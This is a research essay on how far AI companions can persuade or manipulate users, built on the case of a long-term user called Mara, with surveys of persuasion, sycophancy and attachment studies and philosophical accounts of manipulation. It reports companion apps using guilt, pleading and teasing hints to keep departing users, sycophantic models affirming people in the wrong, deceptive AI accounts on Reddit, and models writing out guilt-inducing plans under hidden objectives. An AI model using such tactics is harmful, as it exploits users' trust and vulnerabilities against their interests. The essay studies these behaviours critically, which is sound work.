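Companies often test how persuasive a new model is by having it try to persuade other AI systems that play the part of people, which is cheap and spares real people the unpleasant cases. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine such tests on the same fifteen models. Seven different models came first on at least one test. Among the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation between two tests' rankings of the models was only 0.25.

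Tests of persuasion rank models differently partly because some models refuse some of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 was near the top on most tests of honest argument and near the bottom on the manipulative ones, where it often declined the task and scored zero. In a test of arguing for false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol usually corrected the claim. When it did argue as told, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. A low score can therefore mean that a model is unwilling to persuade in that way, even if it is able to. This is only partly reassuring for users of AI companions, because the provider decides how the model is trained and may later change that training.

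Another dispute is whether results from paid experiments carry over to ordinary life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that they do not, at least in politics. In one campaign before the 2026 American midterm elections, only 1.7% of the voters whom chatbots texted replied. Participants in an experiment have agreed to give their attention, and he suspects they don't hold their views very strongly. Simon also thinks getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing an existing view is harder still. Linch puts current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, counting skills the experiments leave out, such as building relationships and persuading large audiences.

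Linch describes a covert study in which researchers from Zurich had AI accounts argue with people on a Reddit forum. The accounts changed more minds than about 98% of human users did. They also lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. Linch thinks laboratory experiments may understate what AI could do if unscrupulous people used it, because the experiments have ethical limits.

The argument about attention is convincing for election campaigns but much weaker for companions. A campaign has to interrupt strangers, but a companion's user starts the conversation herself, often stays for an hour and tends to trust the answers, much like a participant in an experiment. The point about weakly held views still applies, since people usually care more about their jobs and savings than about a policy a researcher has picked for them.

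### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In all the persuasion experiments described above, the AI had instructions to persuade. Most AI companions presumably have no such instructions for most of what they discuss. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, examined what models do without them. They simulated conversations that began with Reddit questions about politics, marketing, mental health and general knowledge, and had another model check the replies for 40 persuasive techniques. It found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. Of 372 popular human answers to the same posts, 63% contained at least one.

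The figure is less alarming than it sounds. The most common technique, present in 69% of the AI replies, was "logical appeal", and good advisers give reasons. Poungpeth and colleagues also point out that a reply can contain a technique without persuading anyone. Their users were simulated, so the study did not measure whether the replies persuaded real people.

Two of the researchers' other results matter more for AI companions. In conversations about mental health, 53% of the models' replies offered encouragement, compared with 20% overall, so the models may be particularly likely to support whatever a distressed person is inclined to do. When the researchers told the models to persuade, only 4% of replies invited the user to reflect, compared with about 21% without that instruction. A drop like this might be easier to spot in a companion's conversation records than a false statement would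 be.

### What the numbers allow us to say about Mara

Mara's companion may well be able to argue more persuasively by text than any friend or adviser she could have asked. The experiments support this, although they tested AI persuasion on strangers, in short conversations, and mainly on politics. They cannot show that the companion used this ability on her.

Her 20,000-pound investment in the fund is the closest match to what the researchers tested. If the provider had told the companion to promote the fund, the book experiment would give us good reason to suspect that this influenced her. Her sincere statement that the choice was her own would do little to remove that suspicion, because 78% of people in the persuading chat noticed no bias either. But we should not expect the same percentages, because she was risking a large sum of her own money and the shoppers were picking a free book.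 If the provider gave no such instruction, the better comparison is with the chatbot that described every book neutrally, which had only a small effect.

The experiments are less informative about Mara's decision on the job. Whether to move to another city depends mostly on what she wants from her life, so being given many checkable facts may sway her less than it would in an argument about immigration or tax. On the other hand, her companion may have more influence than the experiments measured, because she has spent more than 400 evenings with it and the longest experiment gave people only a handful of conversations. None of the studies tested how well an AI can persuade someone to keep paying for its company, as Mara did when she renewed her subscription.

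Applying the 56% from the book experiment to Mara would be a mistake, because that figure depends on knowing the chatbot's instructions and what similar people chose without them. We know neither in her case. To find out whether the companion steered her, someone would have to read their conversations and the instructions the provider gave it.

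## Whether closeness adds to influence

In the persuasion experiments, people talked to AI systems they had no history with. Mara has talked to her companion for fourteen months, and most people would expect that to make it more persuasive, since we do things for friends that we would refuse a salesman. But closeness can also make advice less persuasive. Teenagers reject arguments from their parents that they would accept from a teacher, and a wife may ignore her husband's views on money because she has heard them for twenty years.

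Closeness could add to an AI companion's influence in at least four ways. A user who trusts it may check less of what it tells her. She may confide more, which gives it more information to use in persuading her. She may give in to it because she is afraid of losing it. Or she may spend so much time with it that she stops asking anyone else. The evidence for each is different, and most of it concerns how attached people become, which is easier to measure than what they do as a result.

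### Confiding in an AI

People can feel close to an AI within minutes. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies with 492 students in Germany. Each student spent about 15 minutes answering questions by text and reading a partner's answers to the same questions, a standard way of making strangers feel close. The researchers had collected the partners' answers beforehand, some from other students and some from PaLM 2, an older Google model that wrote as six invented students, so no participant had a live partner. Participants then rated how close they felt to their partner on a nine-step scale.

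When the questions were emotional and participants believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI (4.48) than to the real students (3.85). In small talk the real students scored higher, though that difference could be due to chance. When the researchers told participants that their partner was an AI, closeness fell, people wrote shorter answers, and the AI's advantage disappeared. The published averages imply a score of about 3.7 whether an AI or a human had written the answers. The statistical test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was inconclusive, so the study's full title slightly overstates the result when it says "only when labelled as human". But people who believed, rightly or wrongly, that they were talking to an AI still came to feel about one step closer to their partner within 15 minutes.

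Kleinert and colleagues think the AI did better because it disclosed more. Its answers contained more words about the self, feelings and other people, and participants disclosed slightly more in return. A human who confides in someone risks being mocked or betrayed, but an invented student faces no such risk. An AI companion can therefore make up any number of confidences to draw real ones from the user.

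The study doesn't show whether this closeness would have made anyone easier to influence. Participants also played a real-money game that measures trust, but nearly half handed over the maximum, so the researchers dropped the analysis.

### Warmth and trust

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested whether a friendly manner and personal tailoring make an AI more persuasive. Their 407 British participants read about an invented city planning a flood barrier. Experts wanted to set money aside for the project's risks, but an assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated them. The assistant had the same prepared arguments for everyone but presented them in one of four styles. The warm versions greeted people, praised their questions and added emojis. The tailored versions explained the arguments with analogies from the person's work,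 studies or hobbies.

The neutral, untailored assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts most. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale. The version with both was about 4 points less persuasive than the neutral one, a gap that could be due to chance. The assistant's style had no detectable effect on people's decisions. With every version, more than half of those who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat.

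People who put more trust in the assistant's competence lost more confidence in the experts, while those who put more emotional trust in it lost less. Yazan and colleagues measured trust only afterwards, so they can't tell what caused what. Still, the pattern is familiar from human friendships, where people can be very fond of someone without trusting their financial advice.

This experiment is good evidence against the idea that any friendly touch makes an AI more persuasive. It is weak evidence about intimacy, because the AI was still a stranger to participants even when it used emojis. The tailored answers were also longer, and once the researchers controlled for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer clear.

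In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people tended to rely heavily on an AI from the start, rather than building up trust over repeated conversations, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. They discussed five reasoning questions, one after another, with an AI that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%.

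A user may therefore trust an AI companion on the first evening rather than after months. Finding out that the AI had been wrong protected people in these experiments, but someone who asks whether to forgive her sister will rarely get such clear feedback.

Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. This seems to conflict with the flood experiment, but a stock phrase like "Great question" is much weaker flattery than agreeing with someone about her own life. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 models posts by people whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong. The models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

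Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives, over eight rounds, with an AI that either tended to take their side or did not. Those with the agreeable AI rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the AI more, thought its answers were better and were more willing to use it again. In another experiment, 804 people read a single reply about an invented conflict. The effects were larger than in the first experiment and held whether the reply sounded human or machine-like.

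Agreement can thus win trust in one session without any closeness, but it mainly pushes people further in the direction they were already leaning. If Mara was half inclined to refuse the job, an agreeable companion could have been enough to make her refuse. It would have been less useful for interesting her in a fund she had never heard of, unless trust earned by agreeing can later make people receptive to new suggestions. One of the 16 young adults interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* described a change that could lead to this. She told her companion that she gave up easily, and it replied that retreating was a smart way to protect herself. After that she trusted it more and asked for its judgement more often.

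### Weeks of use

The best evidence on attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a trial by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In the trial, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned people to them.

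Warmth evidently changed people's feelings much more than it changed what they said they did. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones increased people's sadness when conversations ended by 6.0 pp and their sense of being understood by 10.3 pp, but increased reliance by only 2.7 pp. Reliance meant wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acting on its advice or using its information, so it is the closest thing in the trial to a measure of influence.

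The topic had a larger effect on reliance. People assigned to emotional and personal conversations reported 8.6 percentage points more reliance than those assigned to British policy debates, and the gap widened from about 7 to 10 points over the month. Part of the gap is unsurprising, because a conversation about one's marriage produces more advice to act on than one about housing policy. Still, the result suggests that a fairly businesslike AI could gain influence if people bring it their personal problems.

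Over the four weeks, participants became sadder at parting from the AI and felt less understood by it. Based on participants' ratings, Kirk and colleagues classed 23% as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They regard this pattern as a sign of dependency, though it is not a diagnosis. They estimate that one extra person shows it for every 23 who get a warm AI instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm AI also discusses emotional subjects. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm AI, and the warmest version put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the version that produced the most attachment.

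The AI's access to earlier conversations made little difference to users' attachment. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people discussed relationship problems with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Changes in closeness depended more on repeated contact than on whether the AI had personal information about the user. Both trials count against the idea that people become attached because the AI knows them, but neither tested whether personal information makes the AI more persuasive.

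A third trial, by MIT and OpenAI, points partly the other way on emotional topics. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those assigned personal topics ended up slightly less emotionally dependent (0.06 points on a five-point scale) than those who chose their own. The trials used different measures and comparison groups, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Fang and colleagues found that people who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. They randomly assigned the topics and type of voice but not the time spent, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

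Participants in these trials spent little time talking to the AI. Those in the British trial talked to it for at most about three hours and twenty minutes in total, and those in the ChatGPT trial averaged about two and a half hours. If Mara has talked to her companion for half an hour each night, she has spent more than 200 hours with it. Nobody knows whether the effects level off, keep growing or fade over that much time.

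### Trying to leave

When the British trial ended, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to their AI, although doing so took extra time. Some companies' companions make saying goodbye difficult. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used emotional tactics to keep the user there. (The study's abstract gives 43%, which doesn't match its detailed results.) The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, never used these tactics.

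The researchers then tried five of the tactics on 1,161 adults who had just talked to a chatbot named Jessie for 15 minutes. A separate group of 1,137 read one of the same replies from an imaginary app and rated how likely they were to stop using it.

| Reply to a goodbye | Share of the tactical replies in the apps | Messages people sent afterwards | Extra time they stayed | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
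|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 16% | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 13% | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 34% | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 21% | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |

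All five tactics kept people in the chat longer, but even the most effective added less than a minute and a half. Many of those who kept writing were only being polite, and in a sample of these conversations, three quarters of people said again that they were leaving. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people stayed, while guilt and enjoyment did not.

Pleading and physical threats annoyed people enough that they wanted to quit, so a provider that wants to keep its customers has a reason to avoid both tactics. Hinting that there was more to say was the most effective tactic and provoked no measurable backlash. Commercial pressure might therefore eliminate the crude tactics and leave the most effective one in use. Whether any of these tactics counts as manipulation depends on what makes influence wrongful.

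These results provide little evidence about fear of losing a partner, because 15 minutes is too short to grow to love a chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues found that the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of chat and after 15, so that tactic doesn't need closeness. Guilt could still become important after a year, when a user may believe that her companion depends on her.

The interviews in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* involve users who were attached to their AI companions. One woman had decided to delete her companion after her exams, but their farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. A man wanted to leave an app called Kindroid but went back because its characters moved and spoke so realistically. Another woman's companion wrote that it would kill itself if she left, which frightened her so much that she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. Six of the 16 participants,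 including both women, did end their relationships.

The researchers attribute such behaviour to companies that profit from keeping users. That is plausible for many of the cases, but another user created the companion that threatened suicide and based it on a mentally ill character from a book, so the model may just have been playing the part.

Users can also be reluctant to leave a companion even when it doesn't pressure them to stay. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, quote a Replika user who worried about what would become of his companion if he could no longer talk to it. They point out that AI relationships have no natural end, because a companion can remain available indefinitely, while human friends move away, lose touch or die. They suggest that this could reduce people's autonomy, but offer it as a hypothesis for others to test.

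Fear of loss would matter most if it led people to give in to their companion on other decisions, but there is hardly any evidence on whether it does. One interviewee's companion reacted jealously when she mentioned her human boyfriend, so she started calling him her "boy best friend" in their chats. Nothing in her account suggests that she treated her boyfriend differently.

### Losing other advisers

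A companion could gain influence without becoming more persuasive if its user stops consulting other people. Suppose Mara gives equal weight to everyone she asks for advice. If she asks four friends and the companion, the companion's advice gets a fifth of the weight. If she stops asking three of the friends, it gets half.

Some companions seem to encourage this. When one interviewee's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion told her they might not understand how much the concert meant to her, and promised to support her even if others did not. Another companion agreed that its user should go out and talk to people, then added that until then she would always have it.

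An AI's agreement may also leave a user with fewer people to turn to. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the agreeable AI was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider how that person saw it. A user who then decides not to make up with her sister has one fewer person to ask for advice next time. However, participants only reported their intentions after a single session, and nobody checked whether any relationships suffered.

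Longer studies have mixed results. Akbulut and colleagues report that seeking advice from an AI can change how willing people say they are to seek it from humans, and they cite another study in which AI use reduced satisfaction with human company. But in the month-long British trial, the warm versions had no discernible effect on loneliness or social connection. Using an AI for 5 to 10 minutes a day takes very little time away from friends, whereas someone who spends every evening with an AI companion may no longer hear from hers.

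### What nobody has measured

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how far a long-term AI companion can change its user's beliefs or decisions. The longer trials measured attachment, mood and reliance, but did not try to persuade participants of anything in particular. Jones and colleagues point out that experiments with an unfamiliar AI could underestimate AI's influence if people come to trust a familiar system more, or overestimate it if people learn when to ignore it.

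To test whether closeness adds to influence, a study could recruit people who already have companions and randomly assign them to discuss the same issue with one of three partners: their own companion, an unfamiliar persona with their companion's stored memories, or an unfamiliar persona with no memories. All three would run on the same model with the same instructions to persuade. A fourth group would talk to their own companion about something neutral. The difference in persuasion between the companion and the persona with its memories would show the effect of the relationship, and the difference between the two unfamiliar personas would show the effect of knowledge about the user. Comparing long-term users with new ones would not settle the question, because people who keep a companion for years probably differ from those who don't.

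The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* points between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

people in each group, where *s* is the standard deviation of the changes in opinion. If *s* is 25 points and closeness adds 3 points, that comes to about 1,100 people per group, or 4,400 in all. The researchers would also need a provider's help to copy memories between personas. They should measure a real choice as well as an opinion, ask again months later, and record whether people consulted anyone else before deciding.

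One cheaper option is to repeat the British trial, which already assigns warmth at random, and add a persuasion test in the first and last weeks. Another is to have existing companion users form relationships with a new chatbot. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, gave 110 such users a generic chatbot, and by the third week the users saw it significantly more like they saw their own companions. Three weeks may therefore be enough to create something like the real bond, at least in people who are used to having one.

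Even a good experiment would have to use small, reversible choices to be ethical, so it would provide little evidence about decisions involving jobs or savings. Fear of losing the companion would be the hardest influence to test, because the obvious method, having the companion threaten to leave unless the person complies, would be unethical.

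## Fair persuasion, seduction and manipulation

A good doctor can talk a frightened patient into an operation he needs, and few people would think she wrongs him by being persuasive. A clumsy swindler who phones an old man and falsely says his savings are in danger does wrong even if the man doesn't believe him. So manipulation, which is influence by wrongful methods, doesn't require skill. It is less clear whether enough skill could by itself turn persuasion into manipulation. An AI companion that always found the right words to persuade its user might be manipulating her even if it never lied, threatened or flattered.

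The line between fair persuasion and manipulation depends on which methods are wrongful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulation, including charm, exaggeration, nagging, guilt trips and making someone doubt her own judgement. Some of these mislead the other person, and others only make refusing unpleasant. Philosophers disagree about what the tactics have in common, and a few think they have nothing in common.

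### Three ways of influencing Mara

Each of Mara's decisions can serve as a test case, if we suppose that the companion's words made the difference.

When she asks about the job, the companion replies within seconds with forty facts about the other city. All are true, but most are discouraging and many are trivial. She can't check or weigh them all before she has to answer the employer.

When her subscription is about to run out, the companion writes that it will miss her.

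Before she invests, the companion compares the honest arguments for the fund with what it has learned about her in fourteen months, and uses the only one she cannot resist. Her father kept his savings in cash, inflation eroded them, and he was poor in old age. The companion tells her she is making the same mistake. Suppose the argument is good, because her savings really are in cash and losing value, and the fund would probably protect them better.

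### What could make influence wrongful

Ordinary manipulation seldom bypasses a person's ability to weigh reasons, although one long-standing view defines manipulation as influence that does. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example of such influence if it worked as well as people imagine. By contrast, Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes an unbelieving politician who quotes Scripture to win religious voters. He needs them to reason, because they have to infer that he is like them and therefore deserves their vote. A looser definition, which counts any influence that isn't rational as manipulation, includes too much. Dressing up for a first date gives the other person little evidence of what one is usually like, yet few would call it manipulation.

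*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares a manipulator to someone who adjusts levers in another person's mind. The levers are her beliefs, desires and emotions, and each has an ideal setting. Her beliefs should be true, and she should attend to the relevant ones. She should most want to do what she thinks she has most reason to do, and her emotions should fit the facts. A person acts manipulatively when he tries to move a lever away from the setting he himself considers ideal for her. Someone who describes a famine in vivid detail because he thinks it deserves more sorrow than his listener feels is therefore not manipulating her, although he is trying to change her feelings.

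Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, objects with the case of a husband who tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he has cooked. This is plainly manipulative, but if he means it, her fear for him is warranted and she believes nothing false. Noggle has since argued that such pressure also works through a mistake, because it gets people to act against their better judgement. That may be true of someone who gives in to nagging, but the wife may be right to eat the food.

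Her case is easier to explain if manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. A patient may take a drug only because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. Refusing would be awkward, but he could do it. However, people can manipulate without pressure, as Iago does to Othello with hints and a misplaced handkerchief. Pressure also isn't always wrong, since a good sports coach puts pressure on her players every day.

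In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the person isn't conscious of how someone is influencing her and couldn't easily become so. Iago fits this definition well, but a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone doesn't, even if the nagging works, because they know what he is doing and why.

Klenk thinks these definitions concentrate too much on what manipulators intend to do. In his view, manipulators are alike in not choosing their method because it will reveal reasons to the other person, so he calls manipulation negligent influence. Iago, the nagging teenager and the husband with his lunch all fit, because each uses whatever works. But an applicant who wears a suit to a job interview also does it because it works, not because it shows the employer a reason to hire him, so the definition makes him a manipulator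 too. Klenk might accept this result, since he counts a school cafeteria manager who displays healthy food prominently as a manipulator, but it would mean that a good deal of manipulation is harmless.

Shlomo Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) suggests that manipulation may have no successful definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks cases resemble the clear examples more or less closely, depending on features such as whether the influencer gets into the other person's head, exploits her vulnerabilities or conceals what he is doing. Cohen also uses "manipulation" more broadly than most, to include much of the tact that makes social life bearable, so anyone who follows him still has to say which manipulation is wrong.

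### Where the verdicts part

| Definition of manipulation | Forty true facts | "I'll miss you" | The argument about her father |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No | No |
| Trying to cause faulty beliefs, desires or emotions (Noggle) | Yes, if the aim is to crowd out what matters | Yes, if the aim is pity for feelings that don't exist | No, if the aim is to give the point its proper weight |
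| Pressure short of coercion | No | Yes, though mild | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes, because she can't see how the companion selected the facts | No, because the appeal is in plain view | Yes, because she can't see why the companion chose it |
| Not choosing a method for the reasons it reveals (Klenk) | Yes, if the companion sent so many because quantity works | Yes, if it wrote this because it keeps customers | Yes, if it chose this because she can't resist it |

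The companion may still have manipulated Mara even though the forty facts were true. Noggle's account of manipulation includes flooding someone with so much irrelevant information that she can't concentrate on what is relevant. Purpose matters, however, because someone might send forty facts just to be thorough. The AI that out-argued elite debaters also made far more claims than they did. Those claims were usually relevant, so they were not a flood in Noggle's sense, but nobody could have checked them all during the conversation. Mara could ask the companion for the five most important facts on each side, which a fair adviser would be glad to provide.

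The definitions differ most on the argument about her father, which is also the purest test of skill. It contains no falsehood, pressure or irrelevant detail, so the only possible fault is in how the companion chose it.

### Manipulating with good reasons

Gorin argues that someone can manipulate another person using only good reasons or sound arguments. In one of his examples, Jacques firmly believes that if God doesn't exist, life is meaningless and he has no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and kills himself. James hasn't exploited a bias or interfered with his cousin's reasoning.

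James is a monster, but the wrong might lie in his aim rather than his method. If a sincere atheist had given Jacques the same arguments with the same result, we would call it a tragedy, not manipulation. On the other hand, James could hardly have told Jacques why he was raising the subject. Jacques listened partly because he took James for an honest partner in discussion, so hiding his purpose was part of James's method.

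A defence barrister may privately think her client is guilty, and she chooses whichever arguments are most likely to win. By Klenk's definition she seems to be manipulating the jury. Most of us would disagree, because the jurors know what her job is and another barrister will argue the other side. Choosing arguments for their effect is much less objectionable when the listener knows the speaker is doing it.

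If the provider earns a commission on the fund and Mara doesn't know, her companion is more like James than like the barrister. If nobody gains from her investment, and the companion would have argued against the fund if it had been a bad one, it is more like an old friend who knows how to persuade her. Teachers also choose examples that a particular pupil will understand, so selecting an argument to suit the listener can't be wrong in itself, however accurate the selection.

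Some influence on Mara is unavoidable, but the companion, or whoever directs it, can still misuse that influence. The fact that the companion had to use some argument is therefore not enough to defend its use of the one that worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a similar defence of "nudges", which steer people towards one option through small changes in how a choice is presented. Passengers on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle one of them to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

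It also matters why someone cannot resist an argument. Anyone who follows a mathematical proof has to accept its conclusion, and this doesn't threaten their freedom. But Mara may be unable to resist because any mention of her father's poverty upsets her. We could tell these cases apart by asking whether a bad argument would have worked too. If the companion could have sold her an overpriced insurance policy just as easily by bringing up her father, then she decided out of distress, and it was only luck that the argument was sound. Noggle describes a parallel case in which a man reminds his partner that she may lose her job so that she will be too anxious to argue about whose family to visit at the holidays. A provider with enough conversation records could find out which kind of argument works on Mara. She would find it difficult to tell from her own experience, because a sore point and a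 good reason can feel equally compelling.

### Seduction and emotional pressure

Lovers influence each other by many means besides argument, and most people would hate to lose this. Tillman (2025), in *Love and Other Emotions Across Time*, observes that we want others to sweep us off our feet, and that someone who offers only reasons for a romance is a bore. Most courtship would count as manipulation if every appeal to feeling did.

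In a 2004 essay, the philosopher Sarah Conly examined lovers who whine, sulk or threaten to leave in order to get sex. She describes seduction as inducing weakness of will in another person, and she doesn't admire it, but she denies that it is usually coercion. Anderson explains in *Sex under pressure* that Conly considers pressure coercive only if the threatened consequence is bad enough to leave the other person no real choice and the person making the threat has no right to make it. By this test, a man who says he will end a relationship if it doesn't include sex is within his rights, however much this hurts. Conly writes that "no one has the right to insist that a relationship cause no pain".

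By this standard, a human friend may tell Mara that he will miss her if he means it. His sadness would be a real consequence of her leaving, which she might want to consider. The companion's sentence is probably false, because in most companions nothing is running that could miss her once she stops writing. Conly's defence of the lover doesn't cover it either, because that defence rests on his right to seek his own happiness, and the renewal benefits the provider. Conly is also fairly tolerant of pushy salesmen, but customers can usually recognise a sales pitch, and Mara may not recognise one that takes the form of affection.

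Mara might treat the sentence as fiction. Theatre audiences pay actors to play on their emotions, and the actors don't wrong them. Similarly, if Mara enjoys the companion's sadness as part of a story and renews because the story is good, she isn't deceived. But after fourteen months, she may not know how far she believes the sadness is real.

Sadness is also different from blame. *Sulking into Sex* argues that sulking at a partner for refusing sex often wrongs the partner, because the sulker blames someone who has done nothing wrong and harms her to make her respond to the blame. It is milder for a companion to tell Mara once that it will miss her than to reproach her every evening for thinking of leaving. Some commercial companions reproach users for leaving even a single chat.

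Anderson agrees with Conly that such pressure isn't rape, but thinks she pays too little attention to the background. He argues that the same wheedling puts more pressure on a woman when it comes from a man, because social institutions add to the pressure and men are more likely to become violent if refused. Mara's companion can't hit her, but if it is the only one she talks to most evenings, the prospect of losing it puts more pressure on her than it would on a woman with five close friends. So we can't judge what the companion says to her without knowing something about her life.

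Eric Cave offers a stricter test than Conly. *Editorial* (Musschenga and Heeger, 2009) summarises his view of "unsavory seduction" as making a sexually unwilling person willing by managing her motives in a way that bypasses her concerns, meaning the things she consciously cares about. In an example of Cave's that Gorin quotes, a man who has grudgingly agreed to see a play sets off his companion's buried compulsion to check the stove, so that they turn back and miss the play. This bypasses her concerns because the compulsion that moves her isn't something she cares about.

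In Mara's case, this test depends less on what the companion says than on how its words affect her. If she renews because she is fond of the companion and doesn't want to hurt it, the appeal works through one of her concerns, even though it rests on a false belief. The appeal bypasses her concerns if she renews out of a fear of abandonment that she has never recognised. Cave's test therefore misses some deception that Noggle's definition catches, but it identifies what would be wrong with using her father to frighten her.

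Cave argues in a later article, *Boorish Sexual Pressuring and Significant Moral Risk*, that even mild pressure for sex between people who don't know each other well always exposes the person under pressure to a morally problematic risk. A similar worry applies to providers. Unlike a lover who pleads once with one person he probably knows, a provider whose companions plead with a million subscribers takes a risk with people it doesn't know, some of whom will be fragile.

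Tillman is more favourable to seduction. He thinks it can be ethical if the seducer appeals to desires the other person already has and removes only inhibitions that are pointless or bad for her. In one of his examples, a man wants to join his colleagues for dinner but is afraid they dislike him, and a colleague draws him out by repeatedly leaving the restaurant's menu on his desk. But he calls a sound financial plan a healthy inhibition against buying an expensive stereo. A companion that coaxed Mara past her shyness and into an evening class could therefore be seducing her ethically. One that charmed her out of her caution about 20,000 pounds would need to be very sure the caution was misplaced.

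Good results don't fully excuse a bad method, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into staying away. Most people would forgive the friend, but many would still think it better if he had found an honest way to help her.

### Whether software can manipulate anyone

If software has no intentions, the concepts of manipulation and seduction may not seem to apply to it. Noggle defines a manipulator as someone who tries to lead another person away from what the manipulator considers true, relevant or appropriate. He accepts that a sincere advertiser therefore doesn't manipulate, even if the advertisement is misleading. A companion with no view about what Mara ought to feel could not try to make her feel something else. Tillman likewise doubts that anyone can seduce another person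 without intending to. If they are right, a companion without intentions could sadden its user by saying it will miss her, but it would not be manipulating her.

The easiest reply is that the intention to manipulate may belong to the provider. If its staff have told the companion to discourage cancellations, they are manipulating users through it, as a swindler deceives people with a forged letter, whether or not the companion has intentions of its own. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) warns that a chatbot may serve a company's profits while its user is looking for emotional support.

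But perhaps nobody gave such an order. Suppose the provider trained its companion to keep conversations going, and pleading turned out to work. The companion then pleads because pleading keeps customers, even though no employee decided that it should. A cuckoo chick's begging call exists because it gets a smaller bird to feed the chick, though the chick presumably intends nothing. In the same sense, a companion's pleading can have the function of keeping subscribers.

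Even if a model's pleading brings in extra revenue, that may not be why it pleads. It may plead only because it learned from novels that abandoned lovers do. Researchers with access to the training process could check whether training rewarded longer conversations and whether pleading became more common as a result.

Klenk's definition suits such cases better than Noggle's because it doesn't require an intention to mislead. Training that rewards a companion for keeping people talking favors whatever methods work, whether or not they reveal reasons. Still, we normally call someone negligent only if they could have taken more care. The provider could have done so here, particularly once it had learned what its companion was doing.

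The assumption that software has no intentions is open to dispute. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had 13 language models write out their reasoning before each reply to a simulated user, and scored both the reasoning and the reply for signs of manipulation. If a model writes that it will make the user feel guilty so that she stays, and then does so, it has something that works much like a plan, whether or not it has a mind. The study also gave each model an objective hidden from the user. Varying the objective for one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, changed its tactics considerably, which suggests that a provider's purposes can shape a companion's conduct even if the companion has none of its own.

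The objection matters for deciding whom to blame, and sometimes there may be nobody to blame. Perhaps no one manipulated the woman whose companion threatened suicide, since she had created the character herself. The objection matters much less for understanding what happened to Mara. If she renewed out of pity for feelings that don't exist, her pity was misplaced whether or not anybody intended it. Noggle himself distinguishes acting manipulatively from being manipulated, and he uses the manipulator's intention to define the act.

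### What greater skill changes

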